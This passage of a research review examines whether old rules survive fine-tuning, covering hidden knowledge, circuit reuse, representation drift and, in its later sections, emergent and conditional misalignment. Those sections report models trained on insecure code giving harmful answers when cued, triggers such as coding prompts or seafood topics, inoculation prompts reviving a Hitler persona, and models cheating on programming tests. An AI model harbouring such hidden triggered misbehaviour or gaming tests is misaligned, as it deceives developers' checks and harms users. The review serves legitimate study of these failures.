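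Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) followed up this work in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* and found both hidden knowledge and real loss. They pre-trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped only with those in B. Recall of A collapsed, then partly returned as training on the new people continued, although the model never saw A again. It then declined slowly and permanently. When the new answers overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined steadily, without the collapse and recovery.

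They traced the collapse to a shift that all the old facts share. In a simplified model of memory, the internal state h for an old fact in A moves during fine-tuning at approximately the rate

dh/dt = −α δ̄

where α measures how much the cues for different facts have in common, and δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. Neither depends on the particular old fact, so all of their states move together. As an invented illustration, suppose the right answer to an old question scores 5, and the best of the answers now common in training scores 3. If the shift adds 4 to all the newly common answers, the wrong one wins by 7 to 5. The old answers keep their order relative to each other, and removing the shift brings back the right one.

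Training later reverses the shift by itself because of normalisation, which rescales each internal state to a fixed size. When the common component is large, rescaling shrinks the details that distinguish one fact from another. This does little harm before the model has learned the new facts, but afterwards it relies on those details, so training removes the shift. Changes specific to individual facts keep building up, however, and cause the lasting decline.

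Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by subtracting the common shift in a transformer they had trained on invented biographies, and recall of A no longer collapsed. In an existing language model, they restored old facts by removing one direction from every weight update. These results support the idea that a simple change can hide a lot of old knowledge. They also show that the same fine-tuning procedure can hide old knowledge or gradually degrade it, depending on the new data.

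A change of refund policy might resemble the first case, since all the new answers are concentrated on "14 days". But the new biographies in both studies concern new people and don't contradict the old ones. The studies therefore show that unrelated training can make knowledge inaccessible without destroying it, but not what happens to an answer that training specifically replaces.

### Fine-tuning that strengthens an existing circuit

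Fine-tuning also seems to reuse existing mechanisms when it improves a model. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. Given several sentences like "The apple is in Box F", the model has to complete "Box F contains the". The researchers compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions: Vicuna-7B, trained on user conversations, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, trained on arithmetic.

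The researchers first looked in the original model for a circuit, a set of components that does the task. They found one made up of 72 attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. Some of these heads locate the right object by its position, others pass that position on, and others fetch the object. To test whether the fine-tuned models used the same circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every attention head outside it with an average value and measured the remaining accuracy.

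| Model | Whole model | The 72 heads | Share of accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The heads also kept their roles after fine-tuning. When Prakash and colleagues copied the activity of the object-fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B, the original model performed as well as the fine-tuned one. The old and new models evidently represented the information in compatible ways.

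The change was not especially small, though. A fresh search in the two arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72. Arithmetic training also made the models better at tracking objects, so it did not push them to stop using the old circuit. Prakash and colleagues note that they studied one task and three fine-tuned models, and that further studies would be needed to establish how typical the result is.

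*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) reports results compatible with this view in the Qwen2.5 and Llama-2 families. Fine-tuning mostly changed the weight given to a stable set of internal channels already associated with each ability, and did not create fundamentally new channels.

*HyperRepair* (2026) adds only weak evidence that a fine-tuned model keeps its general ability. It attaches a small extra network to the fine-tuned model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. This brought general performance back to 93.4% of the base model's average score, while keeping 99.5% of the score in the specialised field. The evidence is weak because the extra network may supply some of the missing ability itself.

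### How far the wrapper account extends

These studies agree that much survives fine-tuning, but they disagree about where the change happens. Jain and colleagues often found the wrapper in the later half of the network, while Zheng and colleagues point to the lower layers. When Zheng and colleagues froze the bottom seven layers and stopped training early, accuracy on the original biographies was 44% instead of 11%. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that the disruption is shallow and that retraining the output layers alone can undo it. The tasks and models differ, so all three could be right about their own cases. A developer therefore can't assume that a compact wrapper will be in a predictable place.

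The learning rate matters too, and some of the clearest exceptions come from Jain and colleagues' own experiments. When they fine-tuned the Tracr counting model at their highest rate, it learned to count b's by a different mechanism, and retraining could not restore the old one. Another Tracr model found the fifth-largest letter in a list by sorting the letters and then reading off the right position. When it was fine-tuned to find a letter of a different rank, it could have kept the sorting and changed only the position. It did this at the lowest learning rate, reaching 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning at all three higher rates damaged the sorting step, though the model still scored 99% on the new task at the highest rate.

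Tracr models are unusual because a program sets their weights and they have no normalisation. Models that had learned to count through ordinary training were more resilient. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned these at up to a tenth of the peak learning rate in pre-training, and even at that highest rate, retraining restored the old count. The count did become harder to read with probes, especially where b's had been rare in pre-training. Low learning rates favour wrappers and are also common in practice, so this objection limits the account but leaves it relevant to real fine-tuning.

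The objection that the evidence comes from small models is weaker than it was in 2023. The models that Jain and colleagues pruned and probed had 3 million or 91 million parameters, but Zheng and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues found related effects in models with 7 billion. But these larger models have not had the same range of tests. Prakash and colleagues examined the internals of their models but didn't train against the old behaviour. Zheng and colleagues did train against it in their refusal experiment, where they relied on outputs and retraining to test the result.

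It is harder to extend these findings from abilities to behavioural rules. When the letters were linked, the new counting task used the old count, so the count's survival is unsurprising. The experiments with wrong answers and with twists avoid much of this problem. In the wrong-answer experiment, the model had to give a different answer to the old request, and the effect also appeared without the link. In the twist experiment, the model no longer wrote twists, which made the ability to write them mostly unnecessary. But both tasks still involve a skill that takes many examples to learn. A refund period is a single association, which training might overwrite as easily as it could add something on top.

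Jain and colleagues also stopped fine-tuning the counting models after 10,000 steps, which may have been too early to see the slow loss of representations that Luo and colleagues found.

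## The view that continued training wears the old rule away

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 10 million steps, ten times as long as they had pre-trained, and saw a slow loss of representations.

### A grammar with half its rules deleted

Because they used an artificial grammar, they knew exactly which rules there were to learn. Each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four levels there are 16 tokens. The model sees only these tokens. Every symbol has six alternative pairs, which work as synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols, so each valid sequence has only one derivation. Generating a sequence takes 15 choices of rule, so the grammar allows 24 × 6¹⁵ sequences, or about 11 trillion.

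After a model with 12.6 million parameters had learned this grammar, Luo and colleagues deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol at every level of the grammar. They then fine-tuned the model on sequences from the reduced grammar, which allows about 340 million of them. The new data never used the deleted rules, but the training didn't explicitly penalise the model for using them. For the invented refund assistant, the equivalent would be training on conversations that never mention 30 days.

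To measure behaviour, they had the model write sequences and counted the share of rule choices that used a deleted rule. This share starts at one half. To measure representations, they took a sequence built from kept rules and swapped one pair for a deleted synonym. A model that still treats the two pairs as equivalent should have nearly the same internal activity for both versions:

q = (1/d) E[ĥ(x) · ĥ(x′)]

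Here x is the original sequence, x′ is the version with the deleted synonym, ĥ is the standardised activity across d units, and E is the average over many sequences. A q near 1 means the model treats the deleted pair like its synonyms. For comparison, the researchers also swapped in a different symbol, which gives the much lower q expected once the model no longer recognises the deleted pair.

The share of deleted rules in the model's output soon fell from one half to near zero, while q stayed close to 1. The model could still use deleted rules that appeared earlier in a sequence to predict how the sequence would continue. q fell only after orders of magnitude more steps, and the ability to use the deleted rules declined at about the same time.

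The model stopped using the lowest-level rules first and the top-level rule last. The time it took to stop using a rule grew roughly as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of pairs kept per symbol and ℓ is the rule's level. With three pairs kept, the top level took about five times (3^1.5) as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high-level rule affects each individual token only weakly, so the new data give a weaker signal against it. They can justify this explanation only for the lowest level, and the pattern at higher levels remains an open problem.

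### Why the learning rate affects the two changes differently

Luo and colleagues attribute the early change to a steady push from the new data and the late one to accumulated noise. They trained with Adam, a common algorithm for updating weights, which makes each update about as large as the learning rate η, however large or small the error signal is. If every update moves a weight in the same direction, t steps move it a distance of ηt. To cover a distance D, it needs

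t = D/η

If the direction is random, most of the movement cancels out. The squares of the steps add up instead, so the typical squared distance after t steps is tη² and the typical distance is η√t. Covering the same distance then takes

t = (D/η)²

Suppose a weight has to move 100 times the size of one update. These are the steps it needs at that learning rate and at rates three times lower and higher:

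| Learning rate | Steady push | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 300 | 90,000 |
| Original | 100 | 10,000 |
| Triple | 33 | about 1,100 |

Tripling the learning rate makes suppression three times faster and decay nine times faster, so it also shortens the relative gap between them. Experiments at three learning rates, each roughly three times the last, matched both predictions. The curves for deleted rules in the output coincided when the researchers multiplied each run's step count by its learning rate, but the curves of q coincided only when they multiplied the step count by the square of the learning rate.

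Training remains noisy after the model has learned the new data, because every batch is a different random sample. Many settings of the weights fit those data equally well, and training on them doesn't favour the settings that also preserve the deleted rules. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) derives this kind of drift mathematically. Error correction keeps the weights close to the set of good solutions, but noise moves them slowly along it, which rotates the representations. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) extends the analysis to learning rules that don't follow the gradient of an explicit objective, such as Hebbian rules, which adjust connections according to the joint activity of neurons. In *Flatter, faster* (2022), the speed of movement along a valley of zero loss is proportional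 to the square of the noise strength, so halving the noise makes the same movement take four times as many steps.

The late decay might also occur because training keeps suppressing the deleted rules and eventually damages their representations. To test this, Luo and colleagues changed the training objective to ignore any wrong token once its probability was about 3,000 times lower than that of the model's top choice. The deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate in the output, as expected, but q declined on the same schedule as before. This is good evidence that continued suppression doesn't cause the decay.

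### Weight decay and a pull towards the old weights

Developers often train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. On its own, weight decay leaves (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of a weight after t steps, or about 37% after 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that takes 100,000 steps. Luo and colleagues found that when this time was shorter than the time noise needed to erase the old representations, weight decay determined how quickly they disappeared, but the output took as long to suppress as before.

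Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, reached the same rate in a different way, by studying image classifiers that learn new classes after old ones. Late in training, if the average features of an old class lie outside the directions the network uses for its current classes, weight decay shrinks those features by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step. But weight decay can also protect old information by limiting the growth of the features for new classes, which can otherwise obscure what remains of the old ones.

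Luo and colleagues also tried pulling the weights towards their pre-trained values instead of towards zero. A weak pull delayed the loss of the old representations, and a strong one prevented it for the whole run. Even under the strongest pull, the model stopped using the deleted rules just as quickly and rarely used them afterwards. Suppressing a behaviour evidently takes only a small change to the weights. A developer who keeps a model close to its earlier version to protect its other abilities may therefore also preserve the representations behind the old rule.

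A few old examples in the new data could have a similar effect. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that replaying a small sample of old images was enough to keep the old classes distinguishable inside the network, but restoring the network's answers took many more images. Leftover examples of a 30-day refund policy might likewise keep the policy represented in the network without making the assistant quote it.

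### Learning rates in larger models

On the noise account, the damage done by the time the output changes also depends on the learning rate, η. Suppression takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, and over t steps noise moves the weights by an amount proportional to η√t, so the drift by that point is proportional to √η. Fine-tuning to the same output at a hundredth of the learning rate should therefore leave about a tenth of the drift. This fits the finding by Jain and colleagues that low learning rates left old mechanisms more intact.

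In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four language models, each with about 1 billion parameters, on conversations at several learning rates. They then compared versions of each model that fitted the new data equally well. In all four models, the versions trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their internal activity had rotated further from the original model's.

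The timing fits the noise account less well, because most of the difference arose early in training. Rofin and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of each update. They found that doubling an update's size roughly doubles the rotation but less than doubles the improvement on the new data, so reaching the same loss with larger updates causes more rotation in total, even without a long period of random drift. They measured general abilities and features, so their results don't show when a particular old rule decays, but they suggest that real fine-tuning can damage representations long before noise accumulates.

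They also trace forgetting to the end of pre-training, when developers usually lower the learning rate. This leaves the model's weights at a point where the loss curves upwards more sharply, and such a model loses more of what it learned in later fine-tuning. Two models that learned an old rule equally well might therefore lose it at different speeds.

Raising the learning rate to remove an old rule would put other abilities at risk, but the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) show that a small fixed rate severely reduces performance on the new task. The paper's method lowers the rate when the model's loss on a batch is high and raises it as the model adapts. When a policy changes, the loss is likely to be highest at the start, when the new answers contradict the old ones most, so the method would probably also preserve more of what produced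 the old rule.

### Putting deleted rules in the prompt

If the fine-tuned model still represents the old rules, showing it text that follows them might lead it to use them again. Luo and colleagues tested this by drawing the first eight tokens of a sequence from the original grammar and letting the model write the other eight. The first eight tokens involved seven choices of rule, each with an even chance of being a deleted one, so about 127 in 128 prompts contained at least one deleted rule.

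Once the model had stopped generating deleted rules, nearly every rule it chose within its half of the sequence was a kept one, and deleted rules became even rarer as fine-tuning continued. The rule joining the two halves was a deleted one in a few percent of cases. For a small fraction of prompts, the kept rules allowed no valid continuation, and the model produced either a deleted rule or an error. Much later in fine-tuning, errors in the joining rule became common when the prompt contained deleted rules, because the model could no longer interpret the first half.

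This result suggests that not every surviving representation is a masked rule. For a long period, the model could understand deleted rules but did not use them in its own writing, even right after reading them, much as a person can stop using a word and still understand it.

Luo and colleagues suggest that their two timescales explain why other researchers can recover suppressed abilities with different prompts. In their own grammar, however, intact representations weren't enough for recovery. The model also had little basis for reverting, because the original grammar chose each rule independently, so a deleted rule in the first half had never made one in the second half more likely. In ordinary text, an old form often predicts another nearby, so an assistant reading an out-of-date returns page has some basis for continuing in the same way. The experiment therefore rules out a return caused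 merely by seeing old material, but it could not have revealed gating by cues that once predicted the old rule.

Retraining brought the rules back. Luo and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model on the full grammar again and counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of its rule choices. When they started after suppression but before the representations decayed, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. They ran this test on only one trained model. A model taught only the kept half of the grammar would also have been a better control than a new network, because the fine-tuned model still knew that half, which may have helped it relearn the rest.

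The model relearned more slowly after longer fine-tuning, and this slowing began while a probe could still detect the old representations. Part of the extra time therefore went on undoing the suppression. After the longest fine-tuning, the model took longer than a new network to learn the rules at the lower three levels. Slow relearning can reflect a lasting effect of the training against the old behaviour, as with the mice that never relearned the link between tone and sugar.

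### When new rules replace the old ones

Luo and colleagues came closer to a change of policy. They replaced all the rules at one level of the grammar with newly drawn ones, left the other levels unchanged, and fine-tuned the model on the new grammar for 1.25 million steps.

The model first stopped using the parts of the structure that depended on the changed rules, then slowly rebuilt them. When the new rules were at the top level, its accuracy fell to about what the unchanged lower levels alone allowed. Accuracy fell almost to random guessing when the new rules were at the bottom, because the model could no longer recognise the symbols that every higher rule used. Changes lower down took longer to learn because the model had to relearn more of the hierarchy above them.

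Replacing a rule therefore seems to be more disruptive when more depends on it. Little else depends on a refund period, so it is probably more like a top-level rule. Replacing it might leave most of the old representations unchanged.

But Luo and colleagues tested the model's internal activity only for the new grammar's symbols, which, as they point out, doesn't establish whether the old representations had gone. They also didn't report prompting or retraining tests for the old rules. Their experiment is the one that most resembles replacing an old policy with a new one, but it doesn't show whether the old rules could return.

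Replacement might also cause faster decay than deletion. The hypothesis in the deletion experiment is that the new data on average neither damage nor maintain the old representations, so noise wears them away. New answers to old questions may change those representations directly. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) predicts from a theoretical analysis that forgetting is greatest when two tasks use the same features in conflicting ways, and least when they use separate ones. The 30-day and 14-day rules share nearly everything except the answer, which could make the old rule more vulnerable unless training changes only the final choice between them.

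### From the grammar to French and Python

Luo and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment with real languages. They pre-trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents in which each sentence appeared at random in English or French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French in well under 100 steps, less than 0.1% of the number used in pre-training.

The model's representation of French began to deteriorate only after about step 100. The researchers measured this by comparing the model's activity for real French sentences with its activity for the same sentences with their words shuffled. As the model lost French, the two became more alike. They also measured how much more a relevant French passage helped the model predict the English sentence that followed than an unrelated French passage did. At first, French context helped as much as English context.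 By the end of fine-tuning, it helped little more than it did for a model that had never seen French.

Retraining gave a similar result. When the researchers reintroduced French after 100 steps of English-only training, the model recovered almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, relearning took much longer, almost as long as for a model pre-trained only on English. Both models still learned French faster than a new network, presumably because English shares structure with French.

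This is stronger evidence of erasure than the grammar experiment, because the English-only model is close to a control that was never taught the rule. It meets part of the strict definition, since the fine-tuned model came to resemble the control in its use of French context and in further training. The results were similar for English and Turkish, which have less structure in common. But each fine-tuning condition used only one random seed, and the model was tiny by current standards.

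The two changes were also much closer together than in the grammar, where they were orders of magnitude apart. Weight decay can't explain the rapid loss of French, because its timescale was about 170,000 steps at the settings used and the pattern was similar without it. Luo and colleagues didn't repeat their learning-rate tests on this model, so either noise or a direct push from the English text could be responsible. If English training reused the weights that had represented French, the loss would be systematic and could happen quickly.

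They then tested coding style, which is closer to a behavioural rule. They fine-tuned the 0.5-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open family of code-writing models. In one experiment, they rewrote about 835,000 Python files so that every indentation used four spaces instead of tabs or other widths. In the other, they replaced older ways of inserting values into text with the newer "f-string" form. Neither change affected what the programs did. A similar separation between output and representations appeared only in limited cases, so the pattern is not yet well established for a rule of this kind in a larger model.

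Lanzillotta and colleagues give another reason for caution. Their image classifiers lost old features when trained from random weights, but pre-trained classifiers lost very few, even when training replayed hardly any old images. Most fine-tuned language models also start with extensive pre-training, so the same may hold for them, although the study tested image classes rather than behavioural rules.

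A developer therefore can't choose a number of steps that will reliably remove an old rule. The French model lost much of its earlier knowledge within 1,000 steps, while Jain and colleagues' counting models often kept their old ability after 10,000. The grammar models needed far longer fine-tuning than a developer would normally use for a small policy change. A developer also can't tell from the new model's answers how far the representations have decayed, because the answers look the same before and after.

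### A pronoun rule that disappeared during pre-training

A model can also lose a rule even when its training data stays the same. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether it used "she" after a girl's name, as in "Sue cried because". By step 925, it chose "she" over "he" in 94% of test items. By step 3,500 of the same run, its accuracy on these items was close to zero, though it still chose "he" correctly after boys' names. When they trained the same kind of model on TinyStories, the children's stories that Jain and colleagues also used, the rule survived in all nine runs.

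Examples of the rule remained in the web text throughout, so this was neither fine-tuning nor training on one rule and then another. The rule had to compete with a general preference for "he", which is more common on the web. Li and Sreedhar tracked the competition with the margin

log p(she) − log p(he)

averaged over prompts with girls' names. The margin crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse in both runs where the measure met their standard for reliability.

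An accuracy near zero makes the loss look more complete than it was. Each test item is scored only on which pronoun is more likely, so a small change in preference can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the runs on the full web corpus, the margin ended at an average of −0.52, which makes "he" only about 1.7 times as likely as "she". In the corresponding runs on children's stories, it ended at +3.68, or about 40 to 1 in favour of "she". The narrow preference for "he" in the web runs is compatible with a rule that still has some influence but has been outweighed.

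Internal measurements give only weak evidence that the collapsed model lost information about the name's gender, rather than just changing its choice of pronoun. A simple classifier used the model's activity at the point where it predicts the pronoun to identify whether the name had been a girl's or a boy's. Its accuracy was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing and 96% in the models that kept the rule. But the accuracy had been between 50% and 64% even while the web model followed the rule.

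Li and Sreedhar also tried to preserve the rule by training new models on web text with extra sentences that linked girls' names to "she" and boys' names to "he". In one version, "she" was 3,565 times as common as "he" after the added girls' names, compared with about 8 times in the stories where the rule survived. None of the models passed the test for recovery. One model, which got all its extra sentences before step 2,400, reached 100% accuracy while they lasted but lost the rule again after they stopped. Adding them only after step 2,800, around the start of the collapse, didn't restore the rule either.

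These failures don't show that the rule had been erased. Adding the extra sentences late in training comes closest to retraining a model that has lost the rule, but the model was still training on ordinary web text, which favoured "he". The extra sentences also used different names from the tests, so a model could have learned the right pronoun for the names in those sentences without applying the rule to others. Li and Sreedhar did not retrain a collapsed model on the rule alone, or compare its relearning speed with that of a model that had never learned the rule.

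A competing default explains the results better than erasure does. This default may not have been older than the pronoun rule, however, since Li and Sreedhar describe the preference for "he" as strengthening during training. The temporary recovery is more useful to developers because it shows that a model can follow a rule perfectly while training supports it, then abandon the rule when trained on ordinary data instead. Later training could therefore undo a new policy as well as an old one.

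Whether continued training wears the old rule away seems to depend on model size. Li and Sreedhar tested saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of public language models, and found that every model learned the pronoun rule early. The smallest models then lost it most completely, but this loss no longer occurred once models reached 410 million parameters.

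## The view that the model learns when to follow each rule

An old rule can also survive through gating, in which the model fits the new examples by changing its behaviour only in conversations like them and keeps its old behaviour in the rest. The main evidence comes from Dubiński and colleagues.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This behaviour depended partly on context. After the training, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to general questions 20% of the time, and 65% when the researchers adjusted the prompts to suggest coding.

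Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reduces a model's error both by shifting its general tendencies and by tying some behaviour to features of the training prompts, such as code templates. Later training may reverse the general shift but leave some of these ties in place. They call the result conditional misalignment because harmful answers appear only when the prompt contains cues from the earlier training.

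Only some models are suitable for studying this. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is also highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

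### Benign training after insecure code

In the experiment that comes closest to replacing an old rule with a new one, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary conversations with helpful and harmless answers. They asked the models eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and sampled 100 answers to each. They did this both without a system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of the conversation, and with one that told the model to format its answer as a Python string.

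After 10,000 benign examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times higher than on the plain questions. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning had a rate of 0%.

These percentages represent very few answers. With three training runs, eight questions and 100 answers per question, there were 2,400 answers for each kind of prompt, before exclusions. A rate of 0.41% is therefore about ten answers, and a rate one-tenth as high is about one. If the coding prompt made no difference, it would produce at least ten of the eleven misaligned answers only about 0.6% of the time. But this calculation treats the answers as independent, and they probably aren't. In the model that Dubiński and colleagues show in detail, the failures under the coding prompt were concentrated on two of the eight questions. A quirk of one question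 or one training run could therefore account for most of the difference.

The gap between plain and coding prompts is less likely to be a fluke because it recurred in repeat experiments. It appeared in GPT-4.1, in runs that used a different set of benign conversations, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 after as many as 43,000 benign examples. It also appeared with other prompts related to code. These results establish the direction of the effect better than its size.

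Little of the old behaviour remained after the benign training, even where its cue was present. In a separate experiment, a mixture containing 90% insecure code produced misaligned answers 25% of the time under the same coding prompt. If pure insecure code has at least as strong an effect, the later training removed more than 98% of that effect. A perfect gate would have protected the old behaviour from training on general conversation, but most of the change carried over to the coding context.

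A trace can still be hard to find. If 0.41% of answers are misaligned, a developer who samples 100 answers under exactly the right prompt has about a 66% chance of seeing no misaligned answer. The developer would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The experiment also measured a side effect of the rule the model had learned. The first round of training taught it to write insecure code, but the test counted harmful answers to general questions and excluded answers that were mostly code. The 0.41% therefore doesn't show how often the model still wrote insecure code when asked for a program, and the trained rule might survive more strongly than its side effects. For the invented refund assistant, the equivalent test would ask about other shop policies but not the refund period.

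Other sequential experiments show that benign training works well but that its effect can easily be undone. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) combined 12 versions of harmful training with 12 versions of later aligned training. Misalignment ended up low in most combinations, whether or not the aligned data were related to the harmful data. However, those rates come from a broad set of natural-language prompts, and the models of Dubiński and colleagues also appeared almost free of misalignment on general questions. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) added a third stage that repeated training on the first kind of data. Models adapted to these data faster the longer they had originally trained on them, and realigned models quickly became misaligned again.

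### Harmful and benign examples in one dataset

Mixing the two kinds of data leaves far more of the harmful behaviour, as expected, since the insecure code stays in the data until training ends. These results show that a model can learn when to follow each rule, but they do not show that an old rule remains after training replaces it with a new one.

Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with benign conversations in various proportions. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% and GPT-4.1's below 2.1%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With the coding prompt, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 after training on a mixture with only 20% insecure code. GPT-4o's 22.3% is more than 50 times its rate after training in sequence.

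The cue can be ordinary. After DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on data that included bad security advice, adding "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner" to a question was enough to bring out misaligned answers. On some questions, the rate of harmful answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code in the training data and then fell as that share rose, so a developer can't assume that a single test question will reveal the problem.

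In these mixtures, the harmful and benign examples differed in both format and topic. To separate the two, Dubiński and colleagues built a dataset in which every example was a recipe. Recipes for fish and seafood contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the others were safe. They then asked the general questions in a plain version and a maritime version. These are the results for GPT-4o when 20% of the recipes were poisonous:

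| Plain question | Misaligned | Maritime version | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | The same, in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Guests for a special dinner party | 0% | Guests for a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |
| Bored on a road trip | 0% | Bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |

Since all the training examples had the same form, the model must have learned to use the topic as a cue. It also applied the cue well beyond cooking. But the cue did not fully confine the misalignment in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to plain questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

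In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) explain such gates as spurious correlations. They divide a prompt into a situation x and a request y. In a dataset of bad medical advice, for example, x might be a sentence about the user's illness. If the benign data contain neither medical situations nor medical requests, the model can use either x or y to predict harmful answers. It should learn to give bad advice only in response to medical requests, but it can also learn to behave badly whenever a medical situation comes up.

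If this is right, benign answers to prompts that contain the same situations should break the link. Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice about security, law or medicine, and added benign examples equal to a fifth of that data. In some versions they replaced half of the benign examples with copies of the other half, and attached a sentence describing a situation to each copy. They then asked general questions after a one-sentence cue from the domain of the bad advice:

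| Added benign data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half are plain duplicates | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half carry everyday situations | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half carry situations from the harmful data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Without a cue, the model trained with ordinary benign examples gave misaligned answers only 1.9% to 5.6% of the time. Attaching the right situations to the benign examples removed most of the cue's effect. The model still followed the narrow rule, giving bad advice about 93% to 99% of the time when asked for advice in that rule's domain. An accurate gate would produce this pattern, which is also the best evidence that the training data determine where the boundary lies, because Mai and Kaczér moved the boundary by changing only the data.

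Sentences describing everyday situations accounted for about three quarters of the improvement. This is more surprising, because they came from ordinary conversations and had no special connection with the bad advice. Part of the problem must have been that the ordinary benign examples rarely described a situation before making a request, so the good behaviour didn't fully extend to prompts of that form.

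### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting deliberately makes a behaviour depend on the prompt. The developer trains the model with an instruction that asks for or excuses the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when using the model. *Inoculation Prompting* gives an example in which the training answers are always in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English once that instruction is gone. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program studied a technique of the same name on models that learned to cheat on programming tests.

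In inoculation prompting, the training prompt includes an instruction to behave badly. This makes the bad behaviour unsurprising, so the model can learn to produce it with less change to its general tendencies. But the model might also learn to behave badly whenever it sees such an instruction. Riché and Warncke tested this in seven experimental set-ups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* and found that even a fixed, arbitrary training prompt can keep a learned behaviour from appearing when that prompt is absent. Part of the apparent success of inoculation may therefore come simply from using different prompts in training and testing. Riché and Warncke could not determine how large that part is, and it seems to depend strongly on the set-up.

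Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models later gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code, so the cause must be the training on insecure code with that inoculation prompt.

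Another experiment used 3,000 benign examples and 90 questions whose answers matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. After ordinary training, models that saw this format gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave their name as Hitler at most 1% of the time when tested without a system prompt. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%.

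Instructions with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also revived the persona, so the gate evidently responded to something broader than the instruction's meaning. The gate also varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the name and others gave it 90% of the time.

This prompt also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation, so it is a less clear example of a learned gate than it seems. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, produced a much narrower gate. The persona returned at a rate of 90% under that exact prompt, but did not return when the researchers removed the word "well-known". The developer chooses the instruction but doesn't directly control which other prompts will have the same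 effect.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports similar unpredictability with a special quarantine token instead of an ordinary instruction. Prompts that negated the instruction, or replaced the token with English synonyms, often still elicited misaligned behaviour. The strength of this effect varied widely between seeds.

Some training data leave less behind. Dubiński and colleagues compared training on the model's own answers (on-policy) with training on answers from a different model (off-policy). In every case the training prompts asked for or excused the bad answers. These are the rates of misaligned answers when the researchers restored the training prompt or a similar framing:

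| Model and bad behaviour | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, false trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false trivia answers | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia answers | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6% | 0% |

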